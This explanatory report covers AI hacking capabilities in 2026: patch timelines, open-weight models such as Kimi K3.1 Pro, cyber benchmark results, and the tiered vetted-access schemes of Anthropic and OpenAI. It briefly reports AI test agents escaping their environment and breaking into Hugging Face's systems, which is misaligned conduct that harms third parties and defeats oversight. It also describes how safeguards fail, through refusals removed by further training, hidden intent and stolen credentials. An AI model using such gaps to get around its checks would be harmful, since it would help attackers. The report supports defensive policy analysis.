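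An organisation that takes 43 days to patch is too slow whether the exploit comes after four hours or four days. The difference starts to affect planning once the organisation can patch within about three days, because patching any faster is likely to require automatic updates with little testing.

### The people who write the patches

Most of the agencies' advice is for people who install patches, but patches must be written before anyone can install them. In late March 2026, Alex Stamos, who later organised the letter about Fable 5, said AI companies knew of thousands of bugs that they lacked the capacity to verify or patch. *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'* (Otto, 2026) also quotes his prediction that AI might generate sophisticated exploits on demand within six months or a year. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview 11 days after the article came out.

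The gap is widest in open-source software, where maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported by late May. If a volunteer cannot fix everything within the usual 90-day limit on secrecy, the finder must either publish unpatched flaws or keep waiting while other people's AI tools search the same code.

New Zealand advises organisations to keep a software bill of materials, a list of the components in their software, so they know which open-source flaws affect them. This helps a company react to a patch but does little for the maintainer who has to write it. Funding for open-source repair helps maintainers more directly.

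The British NCSC also wants software makers to prevent flaws. It recommends memory-safe designs, which stop a program from reading or writing memory it should not touch, and CHERI, a technology that builds similar protection into the processor. These could remove whole classes of vulnerability. Stamos told Otto that much of the basic infrastructure might need rebuilding for this reason and that nobody was doing it. Even if somebody starts now, the work will take years, while the agencies' timeline is months.

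### Databases and the clearinghouse

Organisations rely largely on public databases to decide what to patch, and these are also under strain. The US National Vulnerability Database adds details such as severity to entries in the CVE catalogue. Australia expects these assessments to fall behind, which is partly why it advises organisations to consider patching everything.

CISA's approach depends on the data even more. According to Tenable, the agency publishes answers to three of the four questions for every CVE and leaves only the question about exposure to the machine's owner. The directive therefore shifts work from the people who install patches to CISA's analysts. If CISA falls behind, owners cannot tell which deadline applies to a new flaw, and they may put off a patch they should install immediately.

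In August 2026 NIST, which runs the National Vulnerability Database, asked the public how to modernise it. Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek responded in *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI* by proposing four structural changes to rebuild the wider CVE system, arguing that AI-driven threats were outpacing traditional vulnerability management.

President Trump's executive order of 2 June created another channel, a vulnerability clearinghouse, which is a central point for collecting reports and passing them on. It could save maintainers a good deal of time if it merged duplicates, since several AI companies may find the same flaw in the same week. Just forwarding reports faster would not help much, because maintainers are already short of time to act on them. A central store of unpatched flaws would also be a very attractive target for spies.

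### The November 2026 outages

In November 2026 a series of computer failures affected large companies and US government bodies within a week. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, collected the explanations:

| Date | Organisation | Explanation or description |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft | A hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun installing in the summer |
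| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration | A network malfunction, which grounded flights nationwide for more than four hours |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | A software bug that affected internal hardware systems |
| 17 November | Apple | An internal update |
| 17 November | National Security Agency | Problems during maintenance |

United Airlines and Marriott also had technical trouble. The Trump administration said there was no indication that the outages were linked or that attackers had caused them, and Microsoft said AI agents had not caused its own. A person familiar with a cyberattack on the CIA said it had breached an unclassified system, but it was unclear who was responsible, and no link to AI was reported. Most of the outages therefore provide little evidence about AI, but the Microsoft failure does show a risk of moving to cloud services, which Australia suggests. The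 provider handles the patches, but one bad change can affect customers around the world.

The NSA's outage has a closer, though indirect, connection. It affected NSANet, an internal network for classified communications. The NSA described the cause only as "scheduled routine maintenance", but Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems had failed to come back up after staff patched them. The patches were for PHP, a programming language used by many websites. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* attributes the same explanation to several other sources.

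Grantham-Philips and colleagues reported that AI had recently helped find serious vulnerabilities in PHP. But Matishak (2026), in *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network*, reported that nobody had established whether AI or a person found the flaw behind the NSA's patch. The evidence supports only the conclusion that a patch disrupted the network and that AI may have contributed to the need for it.

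The NSA's network disruption lasted three days. By the evening of the first day, the agency had closed its headquarters to most employees. It later staggered arrivals because logging in put the most strain on the network. *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (Matishak, 2026) cites two sources who said the outages did not hamper intelligence operations at the agency's Georgia site or support for the president's trip to Asia.

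Australia had told boards in July to accept that faster patching, including the occasional bad patch, might make internet-facing services briefly unavailable. A three-day outage is longer than that advice described. An internal classified network is also presumably not open to the internet, so the agencies' own priorities would have allowed more time for testing there than on a public website. But haste may not have been the cause, because the PHP alert had come in October, at least 17 days earlier.

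The NSA could hardly have ignored the flaws, and its cybersecurity director co-signed the Five Eyes call for faster patching. On the day its network failed, CISA urged organisations to install another critical update, which fixed a Java flaw that the security company Calif had found with the help of AI.

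## July to December 2026: leaving attack skills out of training, and models anyone can download

A developer can also limit what a model does for attackers by choosing what to teach it. Unlike a classifier or an identity check, this choice stays with the model wherever it runs, so it matters most for open-weight models, which people can run on their own computers. In the second half of 2026, Anthropic and the Chinese company Moonshot AI each limited cyber training for a new model, but both models were still good at hacking.

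### Claude Opus 5

When it released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July, Anthropic said it had "intentionally avoided" training the model on cyber tasks, as it had with Opus 4.8. This means Anthropic did not deliberately train the model on hacking exercises. The model could still pick up information about security from the public web pages in its training data, and Anthropic trained it extensively to write and debug code.

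In the system card, Anthropic compares Opus 5 with its predecessor and with Mythos 5, all with safeguards off:

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets in up-to-date open-source software where the model found a flaw | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| Number of those targets it fully exploited | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Full exploits for known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, in 410 attempts | 2 | 99 | 132 |
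| Attempts that turned a known Firefox crash into a working exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| Multi-stage simulated attacks completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

In June, Anthropic had scored Opus 4.8 at 61.5% on what seems to be the first of these tests. The two figures add up to exactly 100%, so one of them may be the share of targets where the model found nothing.

Anthropic emphasises that Opus 5 is nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but far behind at exploiting them. The gap in exploitation is wide on the open-source and Firefox tests, but on the Chrome test Opus 5 produced three-quarters as many full exploits as Mythos 5. The comparison with Opus 4.8 is more worrying, because Anthropic avoided cyber training for both models and the number of full Chrome exploits still rose from two to 99. Anthropic attributes the improvement to Opus 5's greater general ability.

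The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested an early version of Opus 5 on its cyber ranges and found that it performed similarly to Mythos 5. The model completed a simulated attack on a weakly defended company in eight of ten attempts. On Doing Life, a similar range with some basic defences, it reached step 22 of 23, further than any model had before. It was less consistent than Mythos 5 in the later stages, however.

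The results show that a developer can't assume a model will stay weak at hacking just because nobody set out to teach it. They don't measure exactly what leaving out cyber training achieved, because the models differ in other ways too. An Opus 5 deliberately trained in cyber skills might have been considerably better at exploits.

### What Opus 5 allows and blocks

Anthropic supplemented the training choice with cyber classifiers that let everyone look for vulnerabilities in source code but block penetration testing, exploit generation and searches for flaws in compiled programs. A compiled program, or binary, is the version a computer runs, and it is much harder for people to read than the source code.

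According to the announcement, these safeguards are similar to Opus 4.8's, with stronger limits on a narrow range of cyber tasks, but the system card says they are similar to Fable 5's.

Whether someone is working from source code or a binary is a rough proxy for whether they are authorised. People who maintain a program have its source code, and Anthropic says attackers are more likely to work from binaries. But an attacker can download the source code of any open-source project, and a hospital that wants to check the software in a scanner it bought may have only the binary.

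Defenders can apply to the Cyber Verification Program to have some of the blocks removed. It covers work such as hunting for bug bounties and checking whether a reported flaw is real, and businesses can also apply for permission to do penetration testing. For everyone else, Anthropic's own apps pass blocked requests to Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 rarely produced a full exploit in the results in the table, which may be why the company was comfortable with that fallback.

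### What Moonshot removed

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in late October and planned to publish its weights by 4 November. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of Kimi K3 with much more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for succeeding. The tasks covered hundreds of subjects.

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) summarises what Moonshot published about the model's cyber skills. Moonshot noticed that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities as the extra training increased. It traced this to security material in the general training data and to security tasks among the reinforcement learning exercises. Maier concludes that nobody had trained the model to hack on purpose, which may be right about the intention, although at least some of the exercises were about security.

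For the public release, Moonshot removed the security-related data from both stages and kept the general coding tasks. It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The model received the source code, a short hint and the binary, and had to build an exploit that could run arbitrary code. It had three attempts at each task, with the software's normal protections on.

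Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores alongside those of two other models:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the data removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

### How much the removal achieved

Moonshot's comparison is more informative than Anthropic's because it is between a model trained with the security data and one trained without it. The unfiltered K3.1 Pro scored 57.2 points higher than K3. Removing the data took away 9.5 of those points, about a sixth.

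This probably understates the effect, because a model with three attempts can fail twice and still get full credit. If all tasks were equally hard and each attempt were independent, the unfiltered model would succeed on about 54% of single attempts, the released model on 43% and K3 on 13%. The removal would then have taken away more than a quarter of the improvement. Real attempts are not independent, but the calculation shows how much the answer depends on the scoring method.

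Most of the improvement remained on either measure. The most likely reason is that building an exploit depends largely on general programming skill. A model has to understand unfamiliar code, form a theory about why it fails, write a test and keep correcting its mistakes, just as a programmer does when fixing an ordinary bug. Removing all of those skills would leave a developer with a poor coding model, and K3.1 Pro is good at coding, scoring within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0.

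Some of the remaining ability may have come from security knowledge. Moonshot built K3.1 Pro on K3, so the new model presumably kept whatever K3 had already learned about security, and a filter can miss relevant material. A company that filtered the data from the start of training might remove more of the ability, but at much greater cost.

The 81% is also specific to this test. K3 solved a third of Moonshot's tasks, but American and British government testers found that it could not build a full exploit for any of the 41 Chrome flaws in ExploitBench. Moonshot's tasks therefore seem easier, and K3.1 Pro would probably score well below 81% on the Chrome flaws.

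### A company that trained for the skill

Another Chinese developer, Z.ai, did the opposite and specifically trained its model GLM-5.3 to find and exploit flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In August, Z.ai announced that it would delay publishing the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, because the model was so capable. Vetted security partners took part in the testing, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

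A delay of this kind can reveal a problem while the developer can still act on it. But it gives other people very little time to prepare, since organisations typically take more than a month to fix even flaws that attackers are known to be using.

### What happens to the other guardrails after download

The vendor of a closed model can check customers, run classifiers, keep logs and close accounts only because every request passes through its servers. When someone runs a downloaded model on their own computers, none of these controls exist unless that person adds them. The usage policy may still forbid attacks, but the developer cannot see whether anyone obeys it.

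The only guardrails that come with a downloaded open-weight model are the developer's training choices. But a user can train the model further, which can weaken its refusals or teach it skills that the developer left out. This takes some expertise and computing power, but a capable criminal group or an intelligence service could obtain both.

Users of Moonshot's models may be able to carry out cyberattacks without altering the models first. AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or attack a network. AISI later found the same with K3.1 Pro. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) quotes AISI as saying that the model refused none of its cyber tasks and that the testers did not need to jailbreak or modify it.

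Mistakes are also much harder to correct in a model that anyone can download. Anthropic could take Fable 5 offline in June and bring it back with a new classifier for everyone. Moonshot could do the same for people who use K3.1 Pro through its own apps, but not for copies that other people had already downloaded.

The model's size remains a practical obstacle. K3.1 Pro has roughly 3 trillion parameters and needs far more hardware than an ordinary computer has, so many users will rent it from a hosting company. Hosting companies could check their customers and keep logs, but an attacker can look for one that doesn't. The cost is unlikely to deter a serious attacker, since each successful attack in AISI's tests cost about $42 to run.

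### How far behind open-weight models are

The gap between open and closed models determines how long a dangerous ability stays behind a vendor's guardrails. In July, AISI found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

That month AISI and CAISI also tested Kimi K3, shortly before Moonshot planned to publish its weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it was ahead of GLM-5.2, until then the best open-weight model for cyber tasks, but well behind the leading American models. The American models' average on ExploitBench is from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

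| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76.2% |
| Average step reached in a 32-step network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The leading models fully exploited an average of 20 of the 41 Chrome flaws, while K3 exploited none. But K3 completed the network attack in one of ten attempts. The testers concluded from this that it could attack a small, weakly defended company on its own if somebody gave it access to the network and told it to attack.

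*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* interprets results like K3's as a sign that the alarm about open-weight models may exceed the threat. That was reasonable in August, but it was out of date by 8 December, when AISI published *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). AISI compared the two models on three new ranges with stronger defences, and K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to perform about as well as Mythos 5.

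Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos* reports that K3.1 Pro completed Doing Life in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. With so few attempts, a difference of one doesn't show that either model is better. K3.1 Pro also completed a harder version of the range once. Neither model completed Zero Energy, the hardest of the three.

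AISI thinks the gap has broadly held since July, and the release dates support this. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, almost five months before Moonshot was due to publish K3.1 Pro's weights. The gap is about seven months if counted from April, the date of Mythos Preview, which AISI considered about as capable as Mythos 5. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reached a similar figure for GLM-5.3 using an index of cyber tests from the research group Epoch AI.

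Closed models have also improved. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra have beaten Zero Energy. If the gap between closed and open-weight models stays the same, an open-weight model could do so by the middle of 2027.

The match with Mythos 5 may not extend to all cyber work. AISI builds its ranges around common weaknesses such as outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords. A model can do well on these ranges without being able to find an unknown flaw in a browser, the ability that worried Anthropic most about the Mythos models.

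### What the Five Eyes agencies expected

According to CyberScoop's *Intel agencies*, the Five Eyes cyber agencies warned in June that advanced hacking abilities like those of the leading American models would become broadly available within the year, despite AI companies' efforts to withhold or restrict them. AISI's December result, less than six months later, suggests that the agencies were right about attacks on company networks.

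The same article quotes Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chair of the House Homeland Security Committee, who concluded that federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure need to use advanced American models to find their vulnerabilities before adversaries do. Anthropic made the same argument for a head start with Project Glasswing. The measurements suggest that such a head start lasts roughly four to seven months, which is long enough to repair a browser and update most copies of it, but not to replace the old control systems in a water company.

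### Should developers publish the weights?

Moonshot argues that open-weight models improve security because they let more organisations inspect their own software, including neglected old systems. Baptista (2026), in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, also reports the company's rule that its open-weight models should not be better at hacking than the best existing models. Moonshot says K3.1 Pro meets this rule because it is behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. The company would rather see hacking abilities spread gradually than stay with a few vendors.

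Defenders benefit from models they can download. Project Glasswing reached only a tiny fraction of the organisations and researchers that Anthropic thought would need such tools. A small security firm that cannot get vetted access can use K3.1 Pro for an authorised penetration test, work that the public Claude models would block. A defence contractor or bank that is not allowed to send its code to an outside company can run the model on its own machines. AISI lists private hosting as a benefit of open weights, along with adapting models to specific tasks and some kinds of safety research.

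Companies can also depend on a downloaded model because nobody can cut off their access to it. In June, customers around the world lost access to Fable 5, a hosted model, within hours of a letter from the US government.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made the opposing case in August, when he responded to GLM-5.3 by warning that open-weight models with cyber skills at or near the best available would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI competes with these models, so it has an interest in the argument, just as Moonshot has an interest in releasing them. OpenAI had also had a security failure of its own a few weeks earlier, when AI agents it was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

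Moonshot's position is weakest in its comparison with closed models. The public can use the strongest closed models only behind classifiers, and less restricted versions go to vetted customers. An attacker who can't get past those guardrails doesn't have the abilities that Moonshot uses as its baseline, so an open-weight model well behind the frontier can still give that attacker something new. Anthropic's severity scale for jailbreaks is a better test because it measures how much a tool adds to what attackers can already use.

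Moonshot's rule also sets no fixed limit on what the company may release. Each time a closed model improves, the rule permits Moonshot to release a more dangerous open model a few months later.

How much harm this causes depends on whether defenders can use the same models as effectively as attackers. A company with its own code and programmers to fix it probably can. Many other organisations already know of more flaws than they can fix, so a free model that finds more is of little help to them, while an attacker needs only one unfixed flaw. For the next year or so, open-weight models as strong as K3.1 Pro will probably help attackers more than they help these organisations. That could change if the models become as good at writing and testing fixes as they are at finding flaws.

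Governments can do little once a model's weights are public, so any control has to come earlier. In October, China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates or mutates malware and restricting exports of AI tools that help find vulnerabilities. The draft, which was open for public comment, cites the danger to critical infrastructure, the defence industry and core government systems. If the final rules treat publishing weights as an export, they could affect the next releases from Moonshot and Z.ai far more than any American measure.

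## August to December 2026: access by tier, and tools that show only results

By the autumn of 2026, anyone could download a model that was good at hacking, while most defenders still could not use the best closed models for penetration testing or exploit development. Between August and December, Anthropic and OpenAI widened access by putting restricted models inside security products that show customers only the results, and by letting more professionals prompt the models directly, with stricter checks for more dangerous work.

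### How a hidden model scans code

Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that a model is most dangerous when a malicious user can access it directly and try to steer it. Someone who receives only a patch or a security alert has much less to work with. On 21 August Anthropic therefore began running Claude Security, its scanning product, on Mythos 5 for companies with an Enterprise plan. Until then, only vetted organisations could use the model.

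A scan goes like this:

1. An administrator switches Claude Security on for the company.
2. A user chooses a code repository.
3. Mythos searches the code. The user cannot give it instructions or read its raw output.
4. The product lists the flaws. Each comes with a category from a public list of weakness types, ratings for confidence and severity, and a suggested fix.
5. The user opens Claude Code to make the fix. Claude Code uses whichever models the company already has, so a scan doesn't give anyone wider access to Mythos.
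6. A person reviews the patch and approves it.

The product has since moved to Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

### What hiding the model prevents

A customer who cannot prompt the model cannot ask it to write ransomware, target someone else's running system, or go through the many rounds of trial and error that building an exploit usually takes. The customer still supplies all the code the model reads, so Anthropic and its partners also check that the model keeps to its task.

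The human approval at the end catches bad patches but doesn't prevent misuse, because an attacker could take the list of flaws and never install a fix.

That list is the main weakness of the design. Anthropic describes Claude Security as a tool for scanning code the customer owns, but the announcement doesn't explain how Anthropic checks ownership. An intruder could submit a copy of an open-source project or code stolen from a company. A precise description of a flaw makes it easier to write an exploit, and in Anthropic's June tests even Opus 4.8 could reproduce most known flaws from a general description.

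An attacker would have to sign up for an Enterprise plan and leave a record of payments and scans, which should deter some people. The product also gives attackers less of an advantage than it did in August, because Anthropic has since let the public Fable models look for vulnerabilities in source code. Someone who wants only a list of flaws can get much of the same help from those models.

### Credits, scans and patches for open-source projects

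On the day Mythos 5 came to Claude Security, Anthropic launched the Defender Advantage Fund, which offers $35 million in Claude credits to organisations that help open-source maintainers. Recipients can use the credits to patch flaws in widely used projects, to automate scanning and patching in ways that other projects can copy, or to try designs that resist whole classes of attack. Anthropic is starting with a few large grants to learn what works.

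In October it added OSS Scanner, which gives open-source projects free, regular scans by its strongest models. In the announcement, Anthropic (2026) admitted that Project Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough, although its partners had found many flaws. Anthropic also used the announcement to introduce a programme that sends engineers, models and threat research to the people who defend power grids, water systems and transport networks.

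Because maintainers are short of time, a grant will help most if the organisation that receives it also has people to write and test the patches. OpenAI's Patch the Planet project, run with Trail of Bits, works this way. Experts check the model's findings and prepare fixes, and the maintainers decide what to accept. OpenAI's *Daybreak* gives these totals for 65 open-source projects:

| Stage | Number |
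|---|---|
| Issues identified | 1,885 |
| Patches produced | 661 |
| Patches accepted by maintainers | 458 |

Maintainers accepted 69% of the patches, and the accepted patches equal about a quarter of the issues. By late May, maintainers had patched 14% of Anthropic's serious reports. These two shares are not strictly comparable, because OpenAI counts issues of every severity and doesn't give their dates. Still, they suggest that maintainers deal with a report faster when it comes with a tested patch.

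### Anthropic's three tiers

Some work needs direct access to a model. A penetration tester has to react to what a target does, and no fixed list of outputs can anticipate that. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), published on 6 October, replaced the programme's single level of access with three. The earlier version covered only Opus and Sonnet models, while every tier now includes Mythos. The current rules are in a help page, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*:

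| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking whether reported flaws are real | Authorised penetration tests and red team exercises; developing exploits and attack tools | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers; research into the most severe techniques |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
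| Users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Evidence | Identity and a description of the work | Proof of offensive security work, such as an accreditation or certified testers | Authority to test such systems, and a list of tasks that Red Team Access doesn't allow |
| Security controls | Multi-factor authentication; new API keys at least every seven days | Phishing-resistant authentication, company accounts and devices, limits on outgoing network traffic, background checks | The same, plus single sign-on and malware protection on managed devices |

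An independent researcher with an ordinary paid plan can now apply to use Mythos 5.2 for defensive work by showing a government ID and perhaps taking a selfie. This is a large change from April, when access was limited to a hand-picked list. The tier has no user limit, which suggests that Anthropic considers the permitted tasks fairly safe.

In every tier, Anthropic forbids mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which make a system unavailable to its users), physical damage, extortion and election interference. It also forbids any request that states a malicious intent, though attackers can avoid this rule by hiding their intent. Its safeguards for other subjects, such as biology, stay in place.

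All members must let Anthropic keep records of their use, but organisations that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos can keep it for work on their own systems. The programme normally requires human review of automated safety flags, which Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, does not yet support. For now, only Bedrock customers whose data Anthropic doesn't retain can join.

### The US government's part

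Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access. Anthropic does not name the agencies involved or say whether they can veto an applicant. In practice they probably can, because the government could reimpose June's export controls.

For current models, members of Project Glasswing move into this tier without new approval, according to an October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. The tier is for testing systems that many people depend on, but Anthropic tells most operators of such systems that Defense Access will suit them. A water company that wants to investigate alerts and confirm flaws, for example, doesn't need permission to research the most severe attacks.

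### A small testing firm applies

An imaginary penetration testing firm has six employees, four of them testers. It has been in business for three years and wants to use Mythos 5.2 in tests for its clients, so it needs Red Team Access.

The firm must apply from an Enterprise account or through Anthropic's console for developers, because the cheaper plans qualify only for Defense Access. An administrator submits the firm's legal name, address and registration number, and describes the work. The firm also attests that it has the security controls for the tier. For a business this small, buying company laptops for everyone and arranging background checks could be the most expensive part.

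Next, the firm must show that it really does this work. It could do so with a single document, such as a testing accreditation or a recent credit in the firm's own name for finding a flaw in the CVE catalogue. Suppose it has neither. Anthropic then asks a small firm for four things:

- a business registration at least a year old
- public information about its testing services
- at least two testers with offensive security certifications
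- a statement of work, test report or client reference from the past 12 months, with confidential details removed

The imaginary firm has all four. A firm that opened eight months ago would lack the first, and a consultant working alone would lack the third. Either could still qualify with a CVE credit, which has probably become easier to earn now that public models can find flaws. A credit shows that someone can find a vulnerability and reported it properly, but it is weaker evidence of how that person will treat a client's network.

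Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks but warns that reviews are taking longer because of high demand. If the firm qualifies for Defense Access, it can use that while it waits. Once approved, it can give Red Team Access only to people on the team it named in its application.

The firm still may not test a client's systems. Its approval covers its own code and networks and independent bug bounty work, and Anthropic requires a separate application for each service the firm offers to customers. To apply, the firm registers a "managed service", names a security contact and gets a company officer to sign off. Its own staff must operate the model and review the results, and the client sees only the finished report. Anthropic's review of the application should take about another week, so the whole process takes at least three weeks.

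The extra approval applies the idea behind Claude Security to a service run by people. The client gets the findings but cannot steer the model. Security companies can also apply to build a product on Defense Access if their customers cannot direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic isn't yet accepting applications for products that let customers write their own prompts.

### OpenAI's Daybreak tiers

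OpenAI reorganised its Trusted Access programme on 10 August under the name Daybreak. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) describes two tiers. Daybreak Blue gave vetted defenders GPT-5.6 Sol without the external filters that screen cybersecurity requests, though the model itself could still refuse. Daybreak Red added GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less and to do better at some specialised tasks, such as finding zero-days.

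OpenAI measured the difference with a set of advanced requests, for example to combine several exploits or bypass a login:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

Blue made almost no difference on these requests. But OpenAI built the test from highly dual-use requests, so the results are a poor guide to how often a Blue user would get a refusal in ordinary defensive work.

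The models differed less in ability than in how often they refused, so for many tasks the main benefit of Red access was fewer refusals. GPT-5.6-Cyber was better at turning known flaws into exploits on one test, but GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue access did best on the harder ExploitBench under its usual limit of 300 turns. GPT-5.6-Cyber also scored lower on a test of finding and reporting flaws, which OpenAI thinks is because it sometimes wrote shorter, less detailed reports.

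OpenAI has released several models since, and Blue users don't get reduced refusals on the newest. A help page from OpenAI gives the current arrangement:

| Model | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red | Reduced refusals |
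| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | Reduced refusals, after a separate approval |

Anthropic includes its strongest model in every tier and varies the work each tier permits. OpenAI also varies the models, so a Blue user who wants fewer refusals has to choose an older or smaller model. OpenAI is more cautious with GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models that solved the Zero Energy simulation, but its approach is less useful to a small defender who may need the best model for ordinary work such as analysing malware.

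OpenAI's approval takes effect only after an administrator enables Daybreak for particular people or projects. Someone using Codex must then also switch it on before making a request. This is a sensible precaution, because a programmer who forgets to switch it on keeps the standard safeguards.

### Security companies as intermediaries

OpenAI does not let ordinary Daybreak members use their access for customers. Security companies that want to serve customers this way join the Daybreak Cyber Partner Program. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) lists partners including consultancies such as Accenture, EY and PwC, and makers of security products such as CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks. Partners use the model on their customers' behalf but do not give them access to it.

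OpenAI says partners can build GPT-5.6-Cyber into a product that returns a limited set of outputs, or have their trained staff operate it and give the customer the result. Partners may also use it for penetration tests and red team exercises. A company with no security team can therefore buy a test done with the model without applying to OpenAI. This arrangement reaches many more organisations than individual vetting could, but the partner must check that each client owns the systems it wants tested.

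OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* also commits $1 billion over six months to subsidising access, starting in the United States, with priority for water and electricity suppliers, local governments, smaller banks, non-profits and open-source maintainers. Under a related policy, OpenAI approves every verified US government body for Blue and lets it request Red. Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because it thinks they are more likely to pass the abilities on or use them for something else.

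### Waiting times, refusals and numbers

Anthropic aims to answer Defense Access applicants within two days but has no target for Specialized Access. In October it aimed to answer all applicants within seven business days, so reviews have become faster for the lowest tier and slower for testers. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes a business identity check followed by an internal review, but gives no target for either.

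Refusals were a common complaint before the new tiers. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were experiencing high refusal rates across the leading models. Approval reduces refusals but doesn't eliminate them. Anthropic warns members that its classifiers may still block work their tier allows, and OpenAI tells approved users that it may still block requests that are too ambiguous. Neither company says how often such mistakes happen in everyday use, so outsiders can't tell how much time testers lose to them.

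The companies don't give membership totals on their programme pages either. The best available figure is for Project Glasswing, which Anthropic expanded to about 200 members in June. If each member filled all 25 of its places in Specialized Access, about 5,000 people could use the least restricted tier. The total for Defense Access could be far higher, because an approved company can add as many people as it likes.

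### Where vetting could fail

Four problems could undermine access programmes like these. Both companies have controls meant to deal with them:

| Problem | Anthropic's controls | OpenAI's controls |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen credentials | Phishing-resistant authentication; short-lived credentials | Hardware security keys for individuals; single sign-on for Red; a list of approved internet addresses for GPT-6 Cyber |
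| Dishonest insiders | Background checks and user limits in the upper tiers; stored records | Access only for people or projects an administrator selects; monitoring |
| Untrue statements about security | Automatic checks of some account settings | Technical checks of hardware keys and of the set-up for GPT-6 Cyber |
| Researchers who cannot qualify | Defense Access for individuals; free open-source scans | Blue for individuals; subsidised access; partners' services |

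The controls on stolen credentials have improved most. Until 15 December, members with Defense Access can use API keys that expire within seven days. Seven days is a long time for a thief, because attackers have taken over a victim's cloud systems within hours of stealing a token. After that date, Anthropic will not accept API keys for this tier, and the upper tiers in its console already require members to turn API keys off.

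The replacement is Workload Identity Federation, in which the customer's own login system confirms the identity of a piece of software, which then receives a temporary credential. Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026) presents it as a way to avoid handling permanent keys. A stolen credential soon becomes useless, but the system helps less if an intruder controls a computer that is allowed to request new ones. This is presumably part of the reason the upper tiers require company-controlled devices. Defense Access does not require them. On Anthropic's Team plan, Defense Access also applies to everybody in the organisation, so an accountant's stolen account would come with reduced cyber safeguards.

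Insiders are harder to stop because they pass identity checks under their real names. A background check may reveal a past conviction but can't predict what a tester will do. User limits reduce the number of people who could misuse the model, and account monitoring may catch one who does, but the vendor can't learn from either whether a target's owner agreed to a test. Anthropic makes in-house and government teams confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test beforehand. This is a general promise by the organisation, and the model isn't given the approval for a particular target.

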